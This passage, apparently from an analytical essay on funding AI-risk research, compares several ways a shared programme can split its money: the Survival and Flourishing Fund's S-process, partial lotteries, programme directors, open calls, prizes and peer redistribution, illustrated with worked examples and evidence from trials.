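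The fund's rounds have grown quickly. It distributed about $2 million in its late 2019 round, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2024 round totaled $19.86 million, and the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.92 million for the 2025 round, which had been estimated at $10 million to $20 million. For 2026, the fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million, including new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders.

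In 2024 the fund added two tracks beside its main one, for work on fairness and on freedom. A year later, the three recommenders on the Freedom Track directed $13.99 million, although the fund had estimated $2 million to $4 million for that track. Across the whole round, only $11.82 million went to applications that had flagged freedom as an aim, alone or with fairness. The fund acknowledges that recommenders substantially crossed the boundaries between tracks. Tracks like these could not guarantee a contributor a minimum share for a subject, because recommenders can direct money outside their own track.

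The 2025 round also introduced matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if an organisation raises money from other donors. These pledges made up more than a quarter of the recommended total. The algorithm gave organisations that accepted them a boost to account for the effect of the outside money. That boost is too large if the outside donors would otherwise have given to equally good projects.

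### Averages, votes and separate shares

The S-process deliberately differs from averaging. The fund says that it generally favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over projects that everyone likes. Since 2024 it has also included a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated participant whose curves average those of the real ones. Its choices in 2025 can be compared with those of the three tracks:

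| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |

The first two organisations had strong support on one track but got nothing from the simulated average recommender. FAR AI got most of its money from the simulated recommender, although no track gave it more than $170,000. But the simulated recommender allocated only about a tenth of the total, and its allocations probably depended on what the others had already funded, so a zero from it does not mean that the average recommender saw no merit in a project.

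Power grids in the two-funder example resemble FAR AI, since both funders like them but neither likes them best. If each funder directs its own half and returns are constant, power grids get nothing. If returns fall as spending rises, the ministry will move to power grids once the return on fraud work has fallen by 10 per cent, and the foundation once the return on biological defence has fallen by 28 per cent. A programme could also reserve part of the budget for the average, as the fund does.

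Voting works badly for two equal contributors, because they tie whenever their first choices differ. If larger contributors have more votes, anyone who pays over half the budget decides everything. Letting each contributor approve every cluster it could accept would favour power grids, but also safe choices that nobody thinks are excellent.

Giving each contributor a share to direct protects those in the minority and leaves no reason to exaggerate scores, since they don't affect how anyone else's money is spent. It also removes much of the reason for pooling money. In the 2024 round, two recommenders publicly disowned a $119,000 Freedom Track grant to the Charter Cities Institute. A private donor can accept such a disagreement, but a ministry that helped pay for the grant might have to defend it in parliament.

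The S-process has rarely had to handle conflict between funders in recent years. In 2021 it served several funders, and *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021) referred applicants to the priorities of Tallinn, the largest. Tallinn was the only funder in the rounds from 2024 to 2026. The recommenders disagreed with each other, but he alone decided how much to trust each of them.

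Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka launched in 2026, is for multiple funders. Under the two rules in its launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, participants fund what they value most, and those who want the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The second rule keeps the first donor to act from paying the full cost of a project that others also want. It also gives each donor a reason to understate their interest in a popular project and let the others pay.

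In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that participants can be honest and still do well. He accepts that they could game the system somewhat, but says it would be obvious. He has been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, and says the fund shuts out people who try to game it. A government that pays a fifth of a shared programme's budget may be harder to exclude.

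Mowshowitz's account of the fund's 2026 round is less reassuring. Recommenders faced more than 200 applications after an initial filter. The fund expected each recommender to work about 30 hours, which allows about nine minutes per application, not counting time for meetings. Mowshowitz spent longer and still thought the process was "clearly breaking down". He also found it hard to combine many conflicting considerations into one marginal value for each dollar, a problem with both the curves and ordinary scores.

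Evaluators on the new platform can ignore applications outside their interests. That saves time, but a subject that interests none of them will get no evaluation. Evaluators, who will include Mowshowitz in the first round, also receive 2 per cent of the money directed through them, so they earn more when funders follow their advice. This could encourage them to recommend what funders already like. The platform expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round and to make recommendations by about 23 October 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how its rules work when funders have opposed aims.

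### Specialists who rate their own fields

Experts have their own interests in a ranking. In the 2025 survey, 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one research direction a score of 4 or more for both importance and tractability. This may mean that good opportunities are common, or only that respondents think highly of their own work, since they were rating their own fields.

O'Brien and colleagues say anonymity prevented them from checking whether respondents favoured their own research. Knowing respondents' names would not have been enough, because specialists rated only the categories they had chosen, so there were no outsiders to compare them with. O'Brien and colleagues hoped this design would at least spread any bias evenly across the list.

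Even a small difference in how generously fields score themselves could change the order. If specialists in multi-agent evaluation had added 0.2 points to both of their mean scores, that area would have risen from seventh to fourth. The low rank of deep-learning theory shows that not every field promoted itself, but not how much the others did. The common clusters that would expose strict raters could also expose this bias if the programme recorded each rater's specialism under a code and compared the scores specialists gave their own field with those from other raters.

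Commercial interests are easier to identify. In the disclosure statement of *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker and colleagues report that three of them work for Irregular, a security-testing company, including two who co-founded it and hold equity. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another member of the research team co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents.

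The statement lists recommendations that could expand these companies' markets. Those relevant to Irregular include specifications for red-teaming, auditing protocols, public–private partnerships and security standards. Those relevant to Watertight AI include risk and permission frameworks for agents and formal verification of security properties. At least seven of the 18 areas on the final agenda therefore match a disclosed interest.

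RAND managed the conflict by using independent reviewers with no financial stake in the recommendations. The reviewers read the full disclosure before they began, and RAND asked them whether the method could favour the companies and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

The published scores allow a partial check on the first question. Four of the ten projects rated most important match a disclosed interest. Using the original ratings instead of the team's converted scale reorders those ten. Auditing protocols fall from eighth to tenth, permission frameworks stay third, public–private partnerships rise from sixth to fourth, and formal verification rises from tenth to fifth. The conversion therefore did not systematically favour the companies. The check cannot show whether the companies' staff influenced which projects reached the workshop or how the organisers described them,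 and reviewers who arrive after the voting can do little about either.

### Company money

OpenAI has promised that its gift does not influence which projects the Alignment Project selects. That promise is useful, but staff who hope for another gift may still avoid clusters that could embarrass the donor, such as independent audits of its models. A ban on interference in selection would not prevent this, because the pressure would come from the staff's own expectations. Nobody has shown that staff at the Alignment Project have done this.

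A stronger arrangement would have donors commit money for several rounds in advance, keep their employees off the panels that choose clusters as well as those that choose projects, and require the programme to publish which clusters it drops and why. Public contributors need the same rules, because a government may also prefer to avoid research that exposes its own use of AI.

An independent manager can help as long as it keeps operating. The Meridian Institute was the first manager of the AI Safety Fund, to which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors provided over $10 million. In June 2025 the institute announced that it would be winding down, according to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that the four companies founded. Contributors who rely on an independent manager should agree in advance on who would replace it.

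Wealth from AI companies also reaches programmes through individuals. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic (Estonian World, *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list*, 2026). Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, calls him one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Yet the priorities Shapira attributes to him include liability laws and speed limits on training AI models, which could reduce the value of those shares. A financial interest is a reason to look closely at a funder's choices, but it does not reliably predict them.

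### Who chooses the panel

Shapira was a recommender in the fund's 2026 round, and says that what gets money "all comes down to Jaan's philanthropic priorities". Jaan Tallinn is spending his own money, so he can reasonably choose advisers who share his aims. But in a shared programme, whoever appoints the panel can determine much of the ranking by choosing the experts.

Suppose machine-learning researchers rate cluster X at 4 and cluster Y at 3, while policy specialists rate X at 2 and Y at 5. A panel of eight researchers and two policy specialists gives X an average of 3.6 and Y 3.4. A panel with equal numbers of each gives X 3 and Y 4. With the same ratings, Y ranks higher whenever policy specialists make up more than a quarter of the panel. The programme should decide how much each group will count before it sees the scores, and should publish each group's results separately. Each funder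 could nominate some of the experts, with a limit on how many may come from one discipline or employer.

The list of risks should be drawn up with the same care, because people outside the field may name harms that specialists leave out. The 2025 survey left fairness and privacy unranked for lack of raters, so their absence from the ranking does not show how much the people affected would want those problems solved.

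Health research offers some evidence on what those people add. The James Lind Alliance in Britain brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the most important unanswered questions about a condition. *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research* (Crowe, Fenton and colleagues, 2015) compared such lists with registered trials. Drugs made up less than a fifth of the treatments on the lists, but over a third of those in non-commercial trials and more than four fifths of those in commercial ones. Patients and clinicians wanted more research on treatments such as physical and psychological therapies. The comparison shows that involving them changes the priorities, but not whether following their lists improves health.

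Members of the public have less experience to draw on when they judge AI risks than patients have when they judge an illness they live with. Someone who has lost savings to a voice-cloning scam knows how the fraud worked, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Public meetings also cannot include future generations, and the people who volunteer to attend may differ from those who stay away.

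Public members would therefore contribute most on questions of value. A programme could show a randomly selected panel the estimated effects in the two-funder example and ask how it would weigh deaths against financial losses, or what limits it would put on monitoring. Members could answer without knowing how a language model works. The contributors could still choose weights that differ from the panel's, but they would have to do so openly.

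## Methods that do not rank clusters by estimated impact

A shared programme can divide its money without asking anyone to score clusters. It can draw lots, let one person decide, fund the best proposals from any field, pay for results once they exist, or have researchers pass money to one another. Each method still requires someone to judge impact, but often only once, when the programme writes its rules.

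### How a partial lottery works

In a partial lottery, researchers submit proposals and experts review them, as in any other competition. The funder rejects proposals that fall below a quality threshold and draws lots among the rest. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its Small Research Grants this way since 2022. Its fellows check each application against the threshold, and about 60 per cent pass, according to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025).

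The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only for proposals in the middle group, as Heyard and colleagues explain. The UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) has run a similar scheme, Pushing the Frontiers, since 2023. The scheme funds applications with the highest rating, and those in the next tier can go into a draw.

Both designs can produce awkward results. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a draw among everyone above a threshold can fund a clearly weaker proposal and turn down a stronger one. With three groups, a tiny change in one score can move a proposal from one group to another. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) gives the example of eight proposals competing for two grants. The best proposal wins outright, and two others each have an even chance of the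 second grant. If one reviewer raises a fourth proposal's score by a single point, it joins the draw, and each of the three then has a one-in-three chance. In real review data from two AI conferences and the Swiss foundation, changing one review by one point could shift a proposal's chance of selection by more than 0.3.

Their alternative makes the chance rise steadily with the score. If uᵢ is the average score of proposal i, between 0 and 1, its chance of a grant is

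pᵢ = w × uᵢ + b

where anything below 0 counts as 0 and anything above 1 counts as 1. The funder picks w, then chooses b so that the chances add up to the number of grants. With w at 2 and b at −0.6, scores of 0.4 and 0.7 give chances of 0.2 and 0.8. A large w comes close to funding from the top of the list and a small one to a pure lottery, so w expresses how far the funder trusts fine differences in the scores.

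### What happened when funders drew lots

Applications to the British Academy's scheme rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100. The share from researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13 to 19 per cent, and their share of awards from 11 to 17 per cent. If their success relative to other applicants had stayed the same, the extra applications would have raised their share of awards to about 16 per cent, so on these figures the draw affected awards mainly by changing who applied.

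Interim figures in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* suggest otherwise. Over four rounds, the share of non-white applicants rose from 25 to 35 per cent and the share of non-white winners rose from 19 to 34 per cent. The rise in winners is about seven points more than the change in applications would explain. The two sets of figures cover different groups and periods, and both are before-and-after comparisons, so other differences between the periods may have affected the results.

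The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany compared selection by jury with selection by lot in its "Experiment!" scheme, choosing some projects each way from the same pool of applicants. The scheme funded 183 risky projects between 2013 and 2021, according to Knoke in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*. DORA (2025), an initiative to reform research assessment, reports that the funded group came to include more early-career researchers, more women and more minority subjects, although the mix of applicants hardly changed. The foundation received no complaints from applicants.

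NERC (2025) found weaker results. Gaps in success rates by sex, ethnicity and disability were slightly smaller than under the schemes NERC had replaced, but the change was within the range of chance. Even a draw among all fundable proposals could have done little to close the gaps, because reviewers had already sorted the applications into bands. Similarly, if all the reviewers of AI risk proposals share a prejudice against a line of research, they will reject it before the draw.

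The largest savings come from drawing lots before peer review. Freiraum, a German programme for innovation in university teaching, asks for a short expression of interest, draws lots, and invites only the winners to write a full proposal for review. In 2024 it had 5,792 eligible entries, drew 500 and funded 152. In *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) estimate that everyone's time cost €4.19 million, against €13.13 million for ordinary peer review of full proposals. The second figure is modelled from applicants' reports of their working hours and whether they would have applied anyway. Women's share of grants rose from 38 to about 47 per cent, but the earlier round had been first come, first served, so the rise is weak evidence of how the lottery compares with ordinary review. Applicants split almost evenly on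 which system they preferred.

Freiraum turned away 91 per cent of eligible ideas without assessing them. That may be fine for teaching projects of similar value. But if a programme on AI risk received 800 applications and randomly drew 100 before reading any, a given exceptional project would have a seven in eight chance of being rejected unread.

There is little evidence on the quality of the funded research. Vingre, in *Funding high-risk research*, describes an evaluation of 1000 Ideas, an Austrian scheme that anonymises applications, has a jury pick the fundable ones and then draws lots. Its projects varied more in how often other scientists cited them than the same funder's ordinary grants did, and about a quarter of grantees said they had missed their original objectives. Because the scheme asks for risky ideas, the lottery may have had little to do with either result.

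### The argument for chance

Fang and Casadevall (2016) made an early case for partial lotteries in *Research Funding*. They argued that panels cannot reliably pick out the best proposals and that bias does more harm when few applicants succeed. Avin (2018), in *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds*, added that peer review already contains a lottery. He cites a study of 2,705 Australian proposals that repeatedly redrew each panel's scores at random. In these redraws, 9 per cent of proposals always won funding, 61 per cent never did and 29 per cent sometimes did, so chance in effect decided the outcome for the last group. Applicants spent an estimated 550 working years preparing proposals for a later round, equivalent in salaries to 14 per cent of the funder's budget.

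Avin's other argument is that relying entirely on reviewers tends to limit exploration, because they judge by past experience. In the models he discusses, some random choice helps a scientific community find valuable projects outside what reviewers already know. But it also gives up some of the benefit of experience, which improves the choice among familiar projects.

However, uncertainty alone is no reason to draw lots. If vᵢ is the programme's best estimate of the value of option i, and pᵢ is the chance of choosing it, the expected value of a lottery is the sum of pᵢ × vᵢ. This is a weighted average, so it can't be higher than the largest vᵢ. A programme that believes its estimates, however rough, therefore does at least as well by choosing the option with the highest one. A lottery is justified only if it saves time, it avoids a bias in the estimates, or the programme learns something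 from it.

Rough scores can also carry more information than the defenders of lotteries suggest. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) examined 10,625 papers rejected by a large AI conference to see which ones a funder with a few extra places should have picked. Papers chosen by the reviewers' average score ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in later citations than papers drawn at random. The draw covered all the rejected papers, whereas funders draw only among proposals that pass a threshold, so they would probably lose less by choosing at random. Wang could not verify a citation record for three in ten of the papers, and citations don't measure safety.

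Winners and losers of a fair draw are alike on average, so any later difference between them is a fair estimate of what the grants achieved. The chance to learn this is probably more useful to a programme on AI risk than to most funders. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used a New Zealand lottery to make this comparison. They followed 88 researchers for almost four years and found no clear effect. Winners published 0.95 times as much as losers, but the plausible range ran from 0.67 to 1.39, so the study could have missed even a large benefit. A shared programme with 60 grants would face the same imprecision, and losers who found money elsewhere would make the comparison harder to interpret.

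### Drawing lots among clusters

Drawing lots suits grant proposals because there are many of them and a funder can't usefully give half a grant. There are few clusters, and a programme can divide money between them, so if two look equally good, it should normally fund both. For example, if spending £x million on either cluster averts √x units of harm, splitting £10 million equally between them averts about 4.5 units, while giving it all to the winner of a draw averts about 3.2.

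A draw makes sense if each cluster needs a large sum before it can achieve anything. If two tied clusters each need an £8 million laboratory and the programme has £10 million, splitting the money would pay for neither laboratory, and a draw is a fair way to choose. It also prevents a long quarrel between contributors. A programme short of staff could also draw lots to decide which of several tied clusters to develop first, which would only delay the others.

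The programme could also enter proposals from every cluster into one lottery. Each cluster's share of the grants would then depend on how many of its proposals pass the threshold. If 40 of the 50 that pass are about testing models, testing will get about four fifths of the grants. To prevent this, the programme would have to hold a separate lottery for each cluster and decide how many grants each one awards, which is the decision a ranking is meant to inform.

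Even a single lottery draw involves judgements about impact. Someone has to decide which subjects count as AI risk, how large the grants are and what reviewers must check before a proposal enters the draw. If the entry threshold includes "likely to reduce severe harm", every reviewer has to estimate impact, though only as a yes or no.

### Programme directors

DARPA, the US military's research agency, hires specialists for a few years, gives each a budget and a broad problem, and lets them choose, redirect and stop projects. Reviewers only advise them. Britain set up a similar agency, ARIA, which Parliament exempted from freedom of information law.

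ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme shows how much money one person's conviction can direct. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives the programme's budget as £59 million, more than twice what the Alignment Project had raised by February 2026. David Dalrymple designed the programme around mathematical proof. Teams are to write a language for describing a part of the world, such as a power grid, and the safety rules that a control system must obey there. The control system would come with a certificate, an argument that a computer can check quickly, showing that the system obeys the rules in the world as described.

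An expert ranking would probably not have produced this programme. Raters in the 2025 survey disagreed about work on AI architectures with mathematically verifiable safety, and it ranked in the lower half of the list. When some specialists consider an approach vital and others consider it hopeless, averaging their scores makes it look mediocre, but a director can still fund it. ARIA marks each project as active or closed, but a closed project may have either failed or finished, so it is too early to say whether funding the programme was a good decision.

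DARPA's reputation rests on successes such as the network that grew into the internet, and people remember those better than the failures. The evidence from ARPA-E, an energy agency on the same model, is more systematic. Goldstein and Kearney, whose 2024 study Wang summarises, found that its directors favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about and called creative, and that this did not significantly reduce short-term performance. In 2020, Goldstein and other colleagues compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E had funded with similar firms. The funded firms produced more patents, but their business results were no better than those of other clean-technology start-ups.

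A *golden ticket* gives a reviewer a limited form of the same power, by letting one panel member fund a proposal that the rest would reject. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has used such a vote since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. Wang tested the idea behind golden tickets on the rejected papers. Those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, given their average score, did no better than a random draw. This counts against treating a lone high score as a sign of hidden quality, but it doesn't show how reviewers would use a scarce ticket, or whether they would find more of the rare breakthroughs that the tickets are meant to fund.

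Directors in AI safety also get less feedback than those at DARPA, who can often watch a prototype work or fail. A director who is wrong about how AI systems become dangerous could spend a whole budget without finding out. Splitting the budget among several directors would be safer. Suppose that each has a 40 per cent chance of backing the right approach, that wrong approaches achieve nothing, and that returns follow the √x curve. One director with all the money achieves 40 per cent of the possible good on average. Three directors with a third each achieve about 55 per cent if they choose independently, but still only 40 per cent if they all choose the same approach.

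The contributors judge impact when they appoint a director, because they know roughly what each candidate believes. Choosing between a specialist in formal proof and a specialist in monitoring decides where much of the budget goes. Contributors who disagree about clusters may therefore argue over the appointment instead, with even less evidence than scores would give them.

### Broad open calls

In a broad open call, the programme announces a wide subject, reviewers compare the proposals, and the best ones get grants whatever cluster they belong to. The division of funding between clusters depends on which proposals win. No one has to draw up a list beforehand, so an idea the programme did not anticipate can still win. The Alignment Project's first round came close to this, although its research agenda steered applicants.

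Fields with many practised applicants have an advantage, which can be large. Suppose a funder receives 800 applications for 60 grants, 600 from an established field and 200 from a new one. If the proposals from both fields are equally good, the established field will win about 45 grants. If its proposals score half a standard deviation higher on average because its researchers have more experience of applying, it will win about 54, leaving about six for the new field.

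A large field may deserve a large share of the funding, since a cluster without capable researchers can't use much money. But a cluster may attract few applications either because it is hopeless or because nobody has yet paid people to enter it. A programme can't tell which from an open call, and repeating the call won't help if the new field never gets enough grants to grow.

AI writing tools weaken the method further. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, report that only about 5 per cent of proposals now fall below a quality threshold of 70 per cent, down from about 20 per cent in earlier years. They argue that reviewers can no longer tell much about the science from how polished the writing is. If most scores are close to the top, small differences decide who wins, and reviewers have less information for comparing fields. Bulla and Mikula suggest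 lotteries as one answer. But if every acceptable proposal has the same chance, teams can improve their odds by using AI to submit many adequate ones, so the programme would need to limit entries per team.

A programme can support fields with few researchers through separate calls, small starter grants or help with writing proposals. It then has to decide which fields deserve the help, which means choosing between clusters. Reviewers already make this choice to some extent when they score proposals for potential impact.

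### Prizes and payment after results

With a prize, the programme describes a result and pays whoever achieves it. The programme does not have to predict how far a grant will advance a solution, because it pays after the judges have seen what the team did. It must still estimate how large the risk is, and how much of it a solution would prevent, to decide which problem gets a prize and how large the prize should be.

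DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, had an unusually clear test. Organisers planted flaws in widely used software, and the teams' AI systems had to find and repair them without human help. The winning team received $4 million. DARPA had also paid seven small companies $1 million each to take part, because a firm can't hire engineers with prize money it may never win. If a team must spend £1 million to enter and thinks it has a one-in-five chance of winning, the prize must exceed £5 million for entering to make financial sense. Small university groups may be unable to take that risk however large the prize is.

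Few AI risks have such a test, and for those that do, the test covers only part of the problem:

| Problem | Result that judges could check | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in software | A system finds and repairs flaws the judges planted | Kinds of attack the judges did not think of |
| Misuse of models | Nobody gets past a safeguard within a set period | Attackers with more time or better tools |
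| Hidden aims in a model | A team finds an aim the judges trained into it | Whether aims that arise by accident look the same |
| Provably safe control | A computer accepts the proof | Whether the description of the world is right |
| Systems far more capable than people | None yet | Nearly everything |

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran a prize contest with no firm test for judging entries. It wanted methods for getting an AI system to report what it knows, even when a false answer would please its trainers more. For each of the 197 proposals, the center's researchers looked for a case in which the method would fail. They paid out $274,000 for promising ideas, although nobody had solved the problem. The contest brought in newcomers, but it still relied on expert review.

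The Inverse Scaling Prize, launched the same year, offered awards for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, a result that anyone could measure. It made 11 small awards but did not award its biggest prizes. Later, models of even greater size did well on several of the winning tasks. A programme that relies on prizes must therefore plan for unspent money and for winning results that may no longer hold for newer models.

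Prizes also encourage teams to tailor their work to the test. A team that knows how judges plant hidden aims can build a detector for that technique alone. Secret tests and a second round with new judges would help, but they add cost, and contributors would have to trust judges who can't publish the test in advance.

### Letting researchers pass money on

In 2014, the computer scientist Johan Bollen and colleagues suggested funding research without grant proposals. Every eligible researcher would receive the same basic sum each year and would have to give other researchers a fixed share of everything they received the previous year. Researchers whom many colleagues value would receive more, and so have more to pass on.

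Let the basic sum be B and the share F. If A is the average amount a researcher takes in each year, then in the long run

A = B + F × A, so A = B / (1 − F)

If B is £100,000 and F is one half, researchers receive £200,000 on average, keep £100,000 and pass on the rest. A researcher whom nobody supports receives £100,000 and keeps £50,000.

Suppose two researchers with no other supporters agree to give only to each other. Each takes in £200,000 and keeps £100,000, twice what they would keep without the pact. Any gift from outside the pair also stays within it. Larger rings work the same way and are harder to spot. Bollen and colleagues proposed forbidding gifts to close collaborators and checking the payments for suspicious patterns. In a field as small as AI safety, that ban would stop many of the people who know a researcher's work best from funding it.

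The evidence comes mostly from simulation. Bollen and colleagues used citations as a stand-in for gifts, and the resulting distribution of money resembled that of the main US science funders, with almost no cost for review. The resemblance is reassuring if those funders divide money well. In 2016 the Dutch parliament asked the national research council to try the idea, but no results from a full trial seem to exist.

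A related method, distributed peer review, has been used in practice. *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation* describes a 2024 call in which applicants reviewed each other's proposals alongside the usual panel, and the foundation committed to funding the choices of both. Applicants scored rivals instead of handing over money, but they faced a similar temptation, because a reviewer can improve their own chances by marking a competitor down.

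For AI risk, who receives the basic sum largely determines how funding is split between clusters. If most eligible researchers work in machine learning, as most of the survey's respondents did, most of the new money goes first to that field each year. Researchers judge impact when they choose a recipient, but nobody records their reasons, and they may follow the same fashions as a panel.

### Comparing the methods

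*Funding Research Randomly* (2026) compares peer review, pure lotteries and partial lotteries on cost, impartiality, fairness and how well they pick the best proposals, and describes trade-offs among these aims. The table below compares a wider range of methods from the point of view of a shared programme. Its entries for lotteries draw on trials, but those for prizes and redistribution rest mainly on reasoning and a few cases.

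| Method | Information needed | Running cost | Exposure to shared error | Openness to manipulation | Ease of explanation to contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert ranking of clusters | Scores for every cluster, ideally with curves | Moderate; project review comes on top | High if the panel has one background | Raters can favour their own fields; contributors can exaggerate | Easy to show, but the scoring rule hides choices |
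| Partial lottery among proposals | A quality threshold and a set of eligible subjects | Lower than full review; lowest if the draw comes first | Remains in the threshold | The draw is safe; applicants can send in many entries | Simple rule, but a loss by chance is hard to defend |
| Programme director | One person's detailed view of a problem | Low for applicants; needs rare staff | One person's errors, unless several directors differ | Lobbying and conflicts of interest | Clear who is responsible; reasons may stay private |
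| Broad open call | Comparable reviews across fields | High for applicants and reviewers | High, and it favours established fields | Polished or AI-written proposals | Familiar, but nobody chooses the final split |
| Prizes | A result that judges can check | Low to judge if the test is clear; entrants carry the risk | Lies in the choice of problem and test | Teams can aim at the test | Very easy when the test is clear |
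| Peer redistribution | A list of eligible researchers | Very low, apart from policing | High if researchers follow the same fashions | Rings of mutual gifts | Simple rule, but contributors lose control of the money |
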